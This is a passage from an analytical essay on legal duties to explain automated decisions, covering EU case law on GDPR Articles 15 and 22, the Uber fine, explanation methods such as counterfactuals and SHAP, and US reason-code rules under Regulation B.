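The Court's argument from purpose carries more weight than its comparison of translations. Article 22(3) lets people contest an automated decision, and the Court reasoned that this right cannot fully protect someone who does not understand the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles made the same argument in 2017. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

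The Court's ruling ended the dispute over whether the right to an explanation exists, and it went against Wachter and colleagues' reading of Article 15. The Court used Recital 71 only to support its interpretation of a binding article. It placed the right in Article 15 rather than among the safeguards in Article 22(3), so a person can obtain the explanation with an ordinary request for her data.

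The judges closely followed the opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour, although such opinions do not bind them. They cited it on combining the translations, on the right to an explanation and on how to handle trade secrets.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending someone "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This prevents companies from overwhelming applicants with mathematics, but it also makes it harder for someone like CK to argue that she needs the formula itself.

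On this point the Court relied on the Working Party's guidelines, which ask for the rationale or criteria behind a decision, not the full algorithm. The Court adopted part of this advisory text seven years after the authorities revised it, which made that part law in every member state. It did not adopt the passage in the 2017 draft that denied people a right to have a particular decision explained.

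According to the judgment, the Vienna court could, for example, accept as sufficient a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result in profiling like D&B's. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. In the earlier example of a lender with a points formula, an applicant with a monthly income of €3,000 and one missed payment scored 3 points and needed 5. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment (6 points) or with an income of €4,000 (5 points).

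She learns something useful from either statement without needing to see the formula. But the two statements give her different advice, and the Court did not specify whether the lender may give her only one. The Court also only suggested this form of explanation, so a national judge need not accept it, and a company may use another.

The Court held that complexity does not relieve a company such as D&B of the duty to explain its calculations. According to the expert, D&B used a formula with a value for each factor, so somebody at the company could presumably work through it. The judges did not have to consider a large neural network whose developers cannot fully trace how it reached a result. A lender using such a model owes the same kind of explanation, and nothing in the judgment suggests a lower standard.

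The words "actually applied" may prove the most demanding part of the test, because they require a company to describe what its system really did. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify this herself, and the Court of Justice answered only in part. CK can use her general right of access to check that D&B holds correct data about her. If the real assessment differed from the one D&B showed her, D&B must explain how it arrived at the real one. But the judges did not say that CK must receive the comparison cases that the expert wanted her to use to test the explanation. CK had reason to be suspicious because her papers contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a false but plausible explanation would probably not notice, and would need a regulator or a court to find out.

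### Trade secrets go to a regulator or a judge

D&B had relied on trade secrecy from the beginning, and Austrian law supported this position. According to Richard de la Tour, Austria's Supreme Court treated profiling algorithms as trade secrets. The country's data protection statute also generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or a third party.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. The Court then set out who does the weighing:

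1. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's right of access against the interests of the company and of anyone else affected.
3. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the information or only part of it.

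The Court borrowed this procedure from its 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which concerned personal data as evidence in a lawsuit. It also repeated the warning in Recital 63 that protecting secrets must not be a reason to refuse all information. The Amsterdam court had reached a similar result in the Uber and Ola cases, but had not said who should examine the material that a company wants to withhold.

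The procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Officials can also check whether an explanation is true more easily than CK can, because the GDPR lets them demand any information they need and binds them to professional secrecy. But Richard de la Tour reports the Vienna court's concern that if only the authority sees the details, the person may be unable to judge whether the explanation makes sense, and therefore unable to contest the decision.

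The procedure also requires somebody at a regulator or court to understand the algorithm, and the Vienna court needed an outside expert for a credit score. Most people will not pursue a complaint for years over a small contract. A company that claims trade secrecy in every case may therefore still keep most of its information from most people, unless regulators start checking such claims without waiting for complaints.

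The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Vienna court still had to determine what D&B must give CK. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in a marketing trade publication, reports that in a similar case in September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

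Regulators also returned to writing guidance. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft about the right to an explanation. According to PPC Land, the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how trade secrets limit disclosure. The Court had ruled on both subjects a year earlier, but companies evidently still needed help applying its test when writing to customers. In a survey the authority published the same month, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

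### The fines in Hamburg and against Uber

In the cases described so far, companies faced legal fees, orders to disclose information and, in Uber's case, penalty payments for ignoring a court. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit, and the company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. No fine has come much closer to punishing the failure that CK complained of.

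The fine against Uber is more than 1,600 times as large, but it was for something different. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It investigated incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found two violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

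| | Ban on automated decisions (Article 22) | Duty to inform (Article 13) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the authority found** | Software deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement | Uber did not tell drivers enough about its automated decisions |
| **What the law required** | A meaningful human decision, or one of the exceptions together with its safeguards | Notice that such decisions take place, and meaningful information about their logic and consequences |
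| **A way to comply** | Someone with the power to keep the account open looks at the case first | A notice to drivers describes what can trigger a deactivation and what happens next |

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority counted two kinds of Uber deactivation under the ban. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention in these decisions, and its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said they "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land). The decisions affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through Uber.

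Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute its decisions. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which were also part of the case.

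Uber has appealed, so a court may yet reduce or annul the fine. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that companies had overturned in court, or were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. The Dutch authority based Uber's fine on the company's worldwide revenue, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was a little under half the legal maximum of 4% of revenue, or about €1.78 billion.

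The Dutch authority's finding on the ban required no difficult interpretation, because the authority concluded that nobody had looked at these cases at all. The Amsterdam court had needed to decide whether the Kraków team's work was more than symbolic. Uber also had little reason to be surprised by the regulator's position, since the Working Party had published its view in 2017 that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. In Kaplow's terms, this part of the law already worked much like a rule.

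The finding on information is a weaker precedent for the duty to explain than the €825 million fine suggests. It rests on Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. CK's right to an explanation of a particular result comes from Article 15, which the European Data Protection Board does not list among the provisions in the Uber case. The Board's summary gives a single figure for both violations, so it does not show how much of the fine was for poor information. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, in a separate decision on the same French complaint. Together with the Hamburg fine, the two Uber fines suggest that companies risk much smaller fines for explaining decisions badly than for automating them unlawfully, though three fines against two companies of different sizes are weak evidence.

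Together, the two duties may also leave people with fewer explanations. If Uber has a competent reviewer consider every deactivation, its decisions are no longer solely automated and it complies with the ban. Under the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, drivers also lose their right under Article 15 to information about the algorithm. A company that fears a large fine therefore has good reason to hire reviewers instead of building a system it can explain. Review may still help a driver whom the software wrongly suspects, since a reviewer can restore the account the same day. But it brings back the problem of checking whether the reviewer does more than approve the computer's recommendations.

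Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action against Uber to get compensation for drivers.

### The Digital Omnibus and the future of Article 22

In November 2025, while regulators were applying these judgments, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, on which the judgments depend. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the article would list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

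This last change concerns the exception for contracts, which at present applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. A refused borrower can argue that automation was not necessary because a bank employee could have read the application. Under the Commission's text, that argument would fail, and the bank could use the exception without showing that human review was impractical.

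PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the new text. That is plausible for the ban, because Uber could have argued that it needed to block suspected fraudsters to perform its contracts. But the exception for contracts currently comes with safeguards, including a right to human intervention. If legislators keep these, Uber would still have had to give drivers a real chance to have a person review the decision. The change would also do little to excuse a failure to tell drivers that software was making the decisions.

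The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal, and the Council reached its position only in October 2026. Until they agree on a text, companies must decide whether to redesign their systems for an article that may soon change. A bank that hires reviewers now might find in two years that it did not need them.

As a result, the duty to explain could apply to more companies or fewer. If more companies can lawfully automate decisions about contracts, more of them will owe the explanation that the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as long as Article 15 still refers to such decisions. But legislators could also narrow the definition of an automated decision, which could release credit agencies from the duties they have under *SCHUFA*. A one-sentence amendment would be enough to reverse the Court's ruling that a credit score can be a decision, which came more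 than seven years after the GDPR was adopted.

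## What explanation methods can show, and whether the legal duty gets it

Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company has had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. A lender that uses a short points formula can copy these from its handbook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose model combines several hundred decision trees. The bank has no such formula, but it can run a second program that feeds the model altered data and works out which inputs mattered. Researchers call these programs *post-hoc* methods because they examine a finished model from outside. One such method, counterfactual explanation, looks for a change that would have reversed the decision. Another, Shapley values, divides a score among its inputs.

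A simple lender shows what each method can reveal. It calculates

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 30 × missed payments

and lends to anyone with at least 500 points. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments gets 300 + 160 − 60 = 400, so the lender refuses her. Nobody needs a post-hoc method for a formula this short, but here it is possible to check the method's answer against the truth.

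### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, soon joined Russell in proposing a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), aimed to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that companies could do this without describing the model's internal workings. A company would only have to state which facts about the person would have changed the result if they had been different.

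To find such a statement, a program keeps the model *f* fixed and searches for altered data *x′* that produce the desired score *y′* while staying close to the person's real data *x*. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises altered data that miss the desired score, and the program raises the weight λ until the miss is small enough. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. Because euros and missed payments have different units, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results:

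*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all inputs *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The refused applicant would reach 500 with an income of €65,000 (300 + 260 − 60), or with an income of €50,000 and no missed payments (300 + 200). If she had no missed payments but the same income as now, she would get only 460.

Which of the two successful changes is closer depends on how much income and missed payments vary among the lender's customers. Suppose the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. The distance to an income of €65,000 is then 25/10 = 2.5, and the distance to the combined change is 10/10 + 2/1 = 3, so the program recommends the higher income. If the MAD for missed payments is 2 instead, the distance to the combined change is only 10/10 + 2/2 = 2, and the program recommends that change, although the formula that refused the applicant is the same.

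The choice of distance also mattered in the 2017 experiments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The program mostly altered the earlier grades when it used an unscaled distance, sometimes to impossible values. With the MAD distance, it left those grades alone and altered the exam score and, for black students, their race. The method's ability to expose the network's reliance on race is a real strength. But a lender that found such a result would be reluctant to send it to a customer, and an applicant who hears only about her income doesn't learn whether race mattered too.

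Lenders can often choose among many counterfactuals to send. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in a standard set of German credit data with 20 inputs per person. Some true counterfactuals are also absurd as advice. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reports that, for one refused applicant in German credit data, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked to borrow slightly more. This suggests that the model is faulty, so the applicant might reasonably use it to contest the decision, but it is not a reason for refusing the loan.

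### Shapley values

Shapley values answer the question of how much each input contributed to a score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In the version for models, known as SHAP, the inputs take the place of the participants. The program starts with the average score of a comparison group, replaces the group's values with the applicant's one input at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and takes the average:

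Φⱼ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is the set of inputs that come before input *j* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison group. The results always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, set out:

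*f*(*x*) = average score of the group + Φ₁ + … + Φ_d

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a group that has an average income of €50,000, an average of one missed payment and an average score of 470. Replacing the group's income with the applicant's lowers the score by 40, to 430, and then replacing the missed payments lowers it by 30, to 400. The order of replacement doesn't change these losses, because the lender's formula adds its parts together. The lender can truthfully write that income was the main reason.

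Now suppose the lender compares her with people who earn €52,000 on average and have missed no payments.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Points lost through income | Points lost through missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income €50,000, one missed payment | 470 | 40 | 30 | Income |
| Income €52,000, no missed payments | 508 | 48 | 60 | Missed payments |

The main reason has changed, although the applicant, the formula and the score have not. Both calculations are correct, and the lender chooses between them. It could defend a comparison with all recent applicants as easily as one with the customers it accepted. If the applicant disputes one of the missed payments, a lender that wants to avoid an argument has a reason to choose the group that puts income first. Bordt and colleagues showed the same effect with artificial data on two population groups. When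 they compared a person with everyone instead of with her own group, almost all the weight moved from one input to the other. They found no clear criterion for choosing the comparison group in lending.

Shapley values become harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 50 points from anyone who earns less than €45,000 and has missed at least two payments. The applicant now scores 350. Compared with another applicant who earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, she loses 65 points through income and 55 through missed payments, because the method splits the extra deduction equally between the two. With one fewer missed payment she would gain 80 points, because she would escape the whole extra deduction, but the Shapley values might lead her to expect at most 55.

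### From disagreement to explanation cards

Researchers knew about many of these problems before the courts had settled what companies must explain. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a racially biased model can make its explanations look harmless, including those from LIME, another popular method for ranking a model's inputs. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusing. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary habit, such as trusting a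 favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Bordt and colleagues argued that an engineer debugging a model wants accurate explanations, but a bank answering a refused applicant may want one that she cannot challenge. A complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation, so an inspector cannot prove that the bank chose the wrong one. Bordt and colleagues therefore advised inspectors who can query a model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. This is good advice for a regulator, but it does little for an applicant, who has no access to the model and wants to know about her own case.

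*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), by largely the same researchers as the 2026 paper, examined whether an explanation reveals anything about how a model behaves. According to Günther and colleagues, it established that neither counterfactuals nor SHAP values do so if the model may be arbitrarily complex. They become informative if the company also guarantees something about how the model behaves on similar inputs. For a counterfactual, it is enough to guarantee that the advice still works after small changes in the person's other data, or that the same advice works for similar people.

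Günther and colleagues therefore want companies to issue an "explanation card" with each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports. In their example, a model trained on German credit data rejects a loan application, and the bank advises the applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutsche marks. The bank adds on the card that the advice also holds for larger savings, as long as she does not open a checking account, and that her housing makes no difference. It also warns her that a new job or another dependant could change the result. With only the advice, she might have opened a checking account and been surprised by a second rejection.

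Cards can also warn people not to rely on an explanation. A model of heart disease gave older patients higher SHAP values for age, so a doctor might have assumed that it would predict a higher risk for a particular patient if he were older. When the researchers raised only his age, the predicted risk fell. A card would show the doctor how far the prediction can depart from the apparent trend.

The cards do not solve the comparison-group problem. SHAP values describe a model's behaviour exactly if the model just adds up separate contributions, as the lender's original formula does. Both rows of the table above would therefore pass the tests behind a card, even though they give different main reasons. A lender would have to name its comparison group, and a regulator might have to prescribe one. Günther and colleagues have also not yet tested whether the cards help the people who receive them.

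### What legal experts thought of the methods

An accurate explanation can still fall short of what the law requires. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to judge four types of explanation. They approached about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. In the scenario, a model trained on German credit data had refused a loan, correctly in one case and wrongly in another. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the inputs across all customers, and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE, one for refusal and one for approval.

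| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Does it give enough of the reasons? | Can the customer use it to contest the decision? | Can she check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP for the customer | 8 | A small majority thought not | Evenly divided | No |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 6 | No agreement | A small majority thought so | No |
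| Rules (LORE) | 4 | No | Disagreed or were unsure | Opinions varied |

State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision and wanted plain text alongside the charts. Several found the material hard to follow, including one who said "even me, who has read a paper or two". Their answers differed little between correct and incorrect refusals of the customer, which is understandable because none of the explanations helped much in telling whether the model was right.

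The study included so few experts that differences such as a "small majority" of six people mean little. Most participants were academics from the researchers' own network, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume the bank was honest, so the study did not test the problem that worried Bordt and colleagues. Specialists struggled to understand standard outputs, and this finding deserves the most weight because ordinary customers are unlikely to do better.

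The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual statement might be a sufficient explanation. The experts' mixed view of DiCE is broadly consistent with that ruling. They thought counterfactuals gave a customer something to act on, but one expert did not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Accepting counterfactuals as sufficient therefore helps applicants who want to get a loan later more than those who suspect that the refusal was illegal.

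### Justification instead of explanation

Some of the interviewed experts wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as explain how the model had reached it. Górski (2026) builds a legal argument on this distinction in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. The parties to a court case expect a judge to justify a ruling with facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity or mood behind it. A higher court can then check whether the argument holds. Górski thinks lenders should give consumers the same kind of justification, and calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies a transparency duty on paper without helping anyone.

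The bank might justify refusing the applicant by stating that the repayments would take too much of her €40,000 income, that she missed payments in March and June, and that its published policy and consumer credit law allow it to refuse on these grounds. She could dispute these reasons more easily than a chart, for example by replying that the June payment was late because of a bank error or that the law does not permit one of the grounds.

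Górski relies mainly on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed them, including the logic, significance and effects of the automated processing. This duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender that adds a human reviewer to escape the GDPR's duty to explain would still owe borrowers this explanation. Górski argues that explaining "significance" and "effects" requires more than a technical account, and notes that Berlin's data protection authority already requires justifications for automated decisions.

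The proposal's weakness is that a bank can write a good justification for a decision its model based on other factors. Suppose the model marked the applicant down because of her postcode. The letter about her income and missed payments would read the same, and every fact in it could be true. But if the bank lends to people from other districts with the same income and two missed payments, those grounds do not explain why it refused her, even if they are enough to support the refusal, as Górski would presumably argue. She may then have a discrimination claim that the letter conceals.

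Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards before Górski's proposal appeared, but the cards suggest the best reply to it. Górski is right that raw technical output is useless to most consumers. The remedy can be to make the company translate that output and state its limits, which keeps the explanation tied to what the model does. The GDPR also seems to require this, since the Court of Justice asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied". A justification alone would not meet that test if the model had used a different procedure or different principles.

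Górski would still keep some role for the technical methods. A language model could, Górski suggests, draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit its errors. The justifications would then have the same problems as that output, including its dependence on the choice of comparison group. An applicant needs to know both what counted against her and why the lender is allowed to count it. The expert study offers some support for combining explanations with justifications, but none of these works tested whether justifications help real borrowers.

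### How procedures come to count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how a "regulatory fiction" can become law. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited employment discrimination but left its meaning vague. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up internal complaint procedures to show that they were complying. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became standard. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, sometimes without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

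Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the content of a law comes from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Complaint procedures that companies had introduced partly to look compliant thus became part of a legal defence. Edelman accepted that some of these procedures helped employees, but a court that checks only whether a procedure exists cannot tell which ones do.

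If Edelman's account holds for the duty to explain, companies will develop a standard reply to access requests and officials will come to accept it. The City Council of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's reply to CK, but the courts did not. The Amsterdam judges wanted proof that Uber's review team did meaningful work. In both cases, judges examined what the procedure achieved, a step Edelman found missing in many American rulings.

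Other rulings fit her account better. In a review of European cases, Górski reports that courts have generally let companies meet their duty with high-level information, such as the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation. People were not entitled to enough detail to recalculate their scores. Much of this is a reasonable compromise with trade secrecy. But a lender can change the list of main factors by choosing another comparison group, and a court that does not ask about the group will not notice.

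Court cases also make it seem that people check these replies more closely than they do. Lenders that automate their letters can answer every request on time and show a regulator a complete file, but someone would have to rerun the model on the applicants' data to check whether the letters are true.

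## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States: a similar duty written as a checklist

After winning in Austria, CK waited more than five years to learn what Dun & Bradstreet was required to tell her. In the United States, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty dates from 1976, and a lender can often meet it by ticking boxes on a government form.

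### From the statute to the form

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms. According to a later summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, Congress and the courts expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less, and that applicants who knew the reasons could improve their finances or correct a lender's mistake.

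"Specific" is hardly more precise than the GDPR's "meaningful". But Congress had given the Federal Reserve Board the exclusive power to write binding regulations under the Act. The Board issued regulations for the amended Act in January 1977 and adopted an official staff commentary in 1985. The CFPB took over in 2011 and kept the Board's text, known as Regulation B, almost unchanged.

Regulation B rules out two easy evasions. A lender may not simply tell an applicant that she failed its internal standards, or that her score was too low. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds more detail:

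- The lender must disclose the principal reasons. No number is compulsory, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful".
- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile".
- It need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

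Lenders can copy the wording from sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first form lists 23 reasons, including "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and ends with a line marked "Other". Using the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, a benefit much like the EU's presumption of conformity. If the real reason is not listed, ticking the nearest one is not proper use. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

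The American duty also does not raise two problems that European courts faced. It applies whether software or a loan officer makes the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by hiring reviewers. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. The lender must also give its reasons when it relied on another company's credit score. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to tell the applicant the main factors that lowered that score, but under the commentary these do not replace the lender's own reasons.

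### From a score to a reason code

A reason code is a standard phrase that a lender's software attaches to a factor and prints in the letter. The software has to work out which factors hurt the applicant most to choose the codes. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

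Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant gets 150.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 48 | 8 | 70 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Payment record | 35 | 47 | 12 | 60 | 25 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 31 | 6 | 28 | 3 |
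| Length of residence | 30 | 34 | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **205** | **55** | **230** | **80** |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects length of employment and payment record, while the second selects income and payment record. For a scorecard that simply adds points, these shortfalls are the applicant's Shapley values with the sign reversed. The commentary has therefore approved two comparison groups and lets the lender choose between them. The choice is limited because any other method must produce results substantially similar to those of one of the two.

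The lender also decides how many reasons to give. If it gives four, both methods select the same factors, but the letter includes recent inquiries, which account for only 3 of the 80 points in the second comparison. The applicant cannot tell that this reason hardly mattered. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't say how large a shortfall makes a reason "principal".

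When a model has several hundred inputs, the lender must group them under phrases that people recognise. How it groups them is a third choice that can change which reasons it gives. If three inputs about missed payments each lower an applicant's score by 6 points, they might not be listed separately, but as a group they lower it by 18 points and could become the main reason.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which is not true of a model whose inputs interact. A lender can use a post-hoc method to divide the score among the inputs, but must then show that the resulting reasons are accurate.

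### The circulars on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders owed the same statement of reasons as everyone else even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal accurately. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence, and it could not lawfully use a model that left it unable to give accurate reasons.

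On this reading, a duty to write letters also limits which models a lender may use, although the circular did not ban any type of model. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations and warned that these only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB set no test for whether an approximation was accurate enough. Since correct explanation methods can disagree about the main reason for a refusal, a lender could pass one reasonable test and fail another.

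The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the use of the sample forms. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", since it regards the profession as a sign of low future earnings. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, even though the phrase appears on the CFPB's own sample form.

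The CFPB took a similar view of lenders that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. A customer who reads "purchasing history" might think that she spends too much, when the lender had objected to one visit to a pawn shop. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that a card company had reduced credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

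These examples require more detail than "length of residence", but they are consistent with the commentary. The lender must identify what it counted but need not explain why.

### What remains in force in 2026

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in total that day. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, and saw no strong reason to protect people who had relied on documents that were generally not binding. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the CFPB did not intend to prioritise action against companies that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

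Most of what the circulars required was already in the regulation, the commentary or the notes to the sample forms, all of which remain in place.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific, principal reasons | The Act and Regulation B | In force |
| Describe the factors actually considered or scored | Official commentary | In force |
| Do not tick the nearest reason if it is not the real one | Notes to the sample forms | In force |
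| Do not use a model's complexity as an excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Circular withdrawn, but the regulation has no exception for complex models |
| Validate post-hoc explanations | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Give more detail than "purchasing history" | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

A lender with an opaque model therefore still has to give accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on what counts as accurate or specific. Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, said "the law is still the law" and thought lawyers could still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warned that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

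The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the section on reasons and the sample forms unchanged. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

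This makes a truthful letter less useful to some applicants. A woman who learns that a lender refused her because of her occupation may suspect that this factor excludes far more women than men. In the CFPB's view, she now has no claim under the Act unless the lender meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act requires intent, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not accept the agency's reading.

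The Federal Reserve based the effects test only on congressional reports, including the Senate report that explained the duty to give reasons. The test stayed in the regulation for 49 years, until the CFPB removed it because the Act's text does not mention it. The duty to give reasons is in the Act, so only Congress can repeal it.

### State enforcement: the Earnest settlement

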